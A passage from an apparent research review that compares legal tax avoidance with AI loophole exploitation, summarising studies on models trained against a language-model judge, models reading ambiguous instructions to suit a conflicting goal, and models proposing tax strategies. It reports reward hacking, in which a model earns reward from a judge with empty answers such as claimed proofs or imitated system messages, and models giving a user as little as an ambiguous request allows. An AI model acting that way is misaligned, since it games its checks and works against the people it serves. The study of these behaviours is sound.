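| Fuel-dumping combinations | An unusual set of flights for which the pricing system omits a surcharge | Causal and extremal |
| Mandatory use of flights in order | Skipped flights | Does not fit |
| Voided return flights | Skipped flights | Does not fit |
| Checked bags sent to the final destination | Skipped flights | Does not fit |
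| Automatic detection of skipped flights | Skipped flights | Does not fit |
| Visa checks before international travel | Skipped flights | Does not fit |
| Audits of fuel surcharges | Missing surcharges | Does not fit |

The first three practices resemble recharacterization, because the ticket changes while the traveller's journey stays the same. A traveller who finds a cheap connecting route and flies all of it is choosing a genuine option. This would be a regressional Goodhart effect, but no amendment targets it.

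Six amendments do not fit the tests because they are countermeasures. The tests start from what a person does to avoid a rule, whereas a baggage policy is the airline's response to that avoidance. If we sorted these six by the practices they target, we would mostly be counting skipped flights again.

Recall counts amendments, and several amendments can address one mechanism, so high recall doesn't necessarily mean that a plan found many distinct mechanisms. One plan from the trained model matched nine of the ten amendments, but the ten rest on only about four practices. Part of the plan also concerned avoiding detection, which is closer to evasion than to avoidance.

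### Which flaw a model exploits first

A language model that judges answers can have many flaws, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit only one of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which one. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with a language-model judge as its only source of reward. A model can learn to satisfy such a judge with an empty answer, much as a coding agent can learn to pass tests without solving the task.

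The researchers studied 14 patterns of empty answer. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each pattern, p, and how often the judge wrongly accepted it, a. The model wrote 256 answers per training step, so the expected number of rewarded answers per step, which they call exposure, is

256 × p × a.

In the two runs below, the researchers had first taught the model two patterns.

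| Run | Pattern | Model produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of a proof, without the proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| A | Imitation of a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | No |
| B | Claim of expertise | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| B | Claim of a proof, without the proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | No |

The model's more frequent pattern lost in run A, and the pattern that the judge accepted more often lost in run B, but exposure identified the winner in both. Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs with seven judges, and exploitation occurred in 12. The pattern with the highest exposure won in all 12. The judge's error rate alone identified the winner in 6 of them, and the model's habits alone did so in 2.

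In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, as a legislature might close a loophole. Exploitation still occurred in all four, and exposure correctly predicted the winning pattern in three. Exposure does not predict what happens after the first exploit, and several runs switched later to a pattern the judge accepted more often.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The researchers used GRPO with groups of eight answers. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers, an accepted answer receives a training signal of

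√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

This is about 1.9 when q is 20%, roughly the acceptance rate for hard problems, and 0.7 when q is 64%, roughly the rate for easy ones. An empty answer that passes therefore has more influence when honest attempts usually fail.

The main limitation is that the small model produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers before the researchers added them to its training data. Three control runs without the additions showed no exploitation. The experiments predict which flaw a model will mainly exploit when it already produces the relevant patterns, but they do not explain how it comes to produce them.

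Lyu and colleagues tested no legal rules, but the exploitation of a legal gap may similarly depend on how likely people are to think of it multiplied by how likely courts are to accept it. A gap that courts would nearly always accept does little harm if nobody thinks of using it, and people may sooner exploit a less reliable but more obvious one. However, the winning patterns in the main runs collected at least 234 rewards before exploitation set in, whereas a tax adviser may need only one success before selling a scheme to many clients. Habits therefore probably matter less in law than in training.

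### Ambiguous instructions

In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) created the incentive for avoidance through prompts, without any training, by giving models a goal that conflicted with someone else's wishes. In one test, a model was told to keep as many objects as possible but hand them over on request, and a user asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials. When the researchers asked it what the user wanted, it always answered more than one.

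Another test used rules that combine "and" with "or". Suppose the tax rate is 30% for a client who lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity, and 10% for everyone else. The client has donated but is unmarried and lives in New York.

| How the model groups the conditions | Does the client meet them? | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| (Texas and married) or donated | Yes | 30% |
| Texas and (married or donated) | No | 10% |

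Each question had a second version with the two rates swapped. A model that always grouped the conditions the same way would therefore get the lower rate half the time, and could do better only by changing its reading to suit the client. A similar test used the rules of a card game, where the goal was to score as many points as possible.

Choi and colleagues put the results on a scale from 0, for always getting the lower number, to 100, for always getting the higher one.

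| Test | Consistent reading | Full exploitation | Most exploitative model | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 50 | 100 | Claude-3.7-Sonnet, 69.8 | 40% |
| Tax | 50 | 0 | Qwen-2.5-72B, 31.2 | 38% |

Even these models fell well short of full exploitation. Claude-3.7-Sonnet scored 39.2 in the tax test, only 22% of the way there. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of what newer ones would do.

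The tax result is also harder to interpret. Qwen-2.5-72B chose the higher rate only 4% of the time when asked which one the government would prefer. Some models' answers included the reasoning that high rates might reduce revenue. If a model's prediction is that the government prefers less tax, there may be no conflict between a lower rate and the government's wishes for it to exploit.

These loopholes are ambiguities, so the tests show that models can select a convenient reading, but they are not evidence of a Goodhart effect.

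### Tax strategies on request

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, asked models directly for tax strategies. They collected 36 known American strategies, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct and check. They then gave two models the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goals, but none of the steps.

A tax expert gave full marks to 11 of the 36 strategies that o1-preview proposed and to 7 of those from Claude 3.5. A strategy could differ from the known one and still earn full marks if it worked legally, met the goals and made commercial sense. The models had a considerable advantage over a human adviser, who would have to find the right provisions among hundreds of thousands of pages.

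One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. In outline, it gives a taxpayer a larger share of a loss than of the matching gain. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found no earlier description of it, but tax advisers tend to keep their plans private, so someone may have thought of it before.

Models were unreliable at checking strategies. The researchers changed one step in each known strategy so that it would definitely fail, then asked three reasoning models, all newer than the two that proposed strategies, whether the result was at least viable, meaning that a taxpayer would have a reasonable legal basis for it. Each model rated the altered strategy viable or better in 12 to 20 of the 36 cases. The models' scores for newly written strategies also agreed poorly with the expert's, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.48. A tax authority that used such models to search for loopholes would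 need experts to discard many false leads.

### A search through several countries' rules

In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) used a search program to find loopholes. The program set up subsidiaries in several countries, moved or licensed a patent between them, and calculated each company's tax. A language model only helped to translate legal text into formal rules, and the researchers found this translation to be the main bottleneck.

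Revenue in each country was fixed, so every complete plan involved the same business. When the researchers ranked the plans by after-tax profit, the profits fell in sharp steps, though they would hardly have varied if the tax rules treated equivalent arrangements alike. The researchers counted how often each group of plans used each legal provision. Two Dutch provisions each appeared about 2.9 times per plan in the most profitable group and at most 0.6 times per plan in any other.

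This is close to a comparison of one taxpayer's options, which we lack for ordinary tax planning. The steps look more like a few large errors than normally distributed noise. But they are weak evidence about real tax codes, because the researchers formalized only a small selection of rules and chose a well-known scheme as their example.

The program recovered the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which multinational companies used until about 2020. The scheme relied on differences between countries' rules, as hybrid mismatches do. An optimizer with a single goal can therefore find this kind of avoidance once it faces several tax authorities.

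### Results by form of avoidance

None of these five papers reports how often its system relabelled a transaction, split one, stayed just below a threshold or worked at the edge of a definition.

| Study | Source of the loopholes | Main breakdown of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Training for a high score | Method, model, and real or planted loopholes |
| Lyu and colleagues | Training to satisfy a judge | Judge and pattern of empty answer |
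| Choi and colleagues | A conflicting goal in the prompt | Model and kind of ambiguity |
| Blair-Stanek and colleagues | A direct request | Model and task |
| Fratrič and colleagues | A search program | Legal provision |

Blair-Stanek and colleagues classify 21 of their 36 strategies as legal cleverness, 10 as deferral of tax and 5 as shifting income between taxpayers. They give no success rates for these groups. The groups also don't correspond to the forms of avoidance, since someone could defer tax by relabelling a payment or by splitting it, for example.

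It is therefore unknown whether a model under reward pressure splits transactions as readily as it relabels them, or whether it favours the same forms as people do. Researchers could begin by labelling every SocioHack plan and amendment by form and comparing the plans with the amendments. The synthetic systems contain too few planted instances for this, with 26 across ten types, fewer than three per type on average.

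A fair comparison would also need people to write plans for the same rules with the same scoring table. The historical amendments record only the avoidance that institutions noticed and chose to stop, so they may not represent what people usually do. The simulator would have to accept actions that its builders had not listed in order to test work at the edge of a definition.
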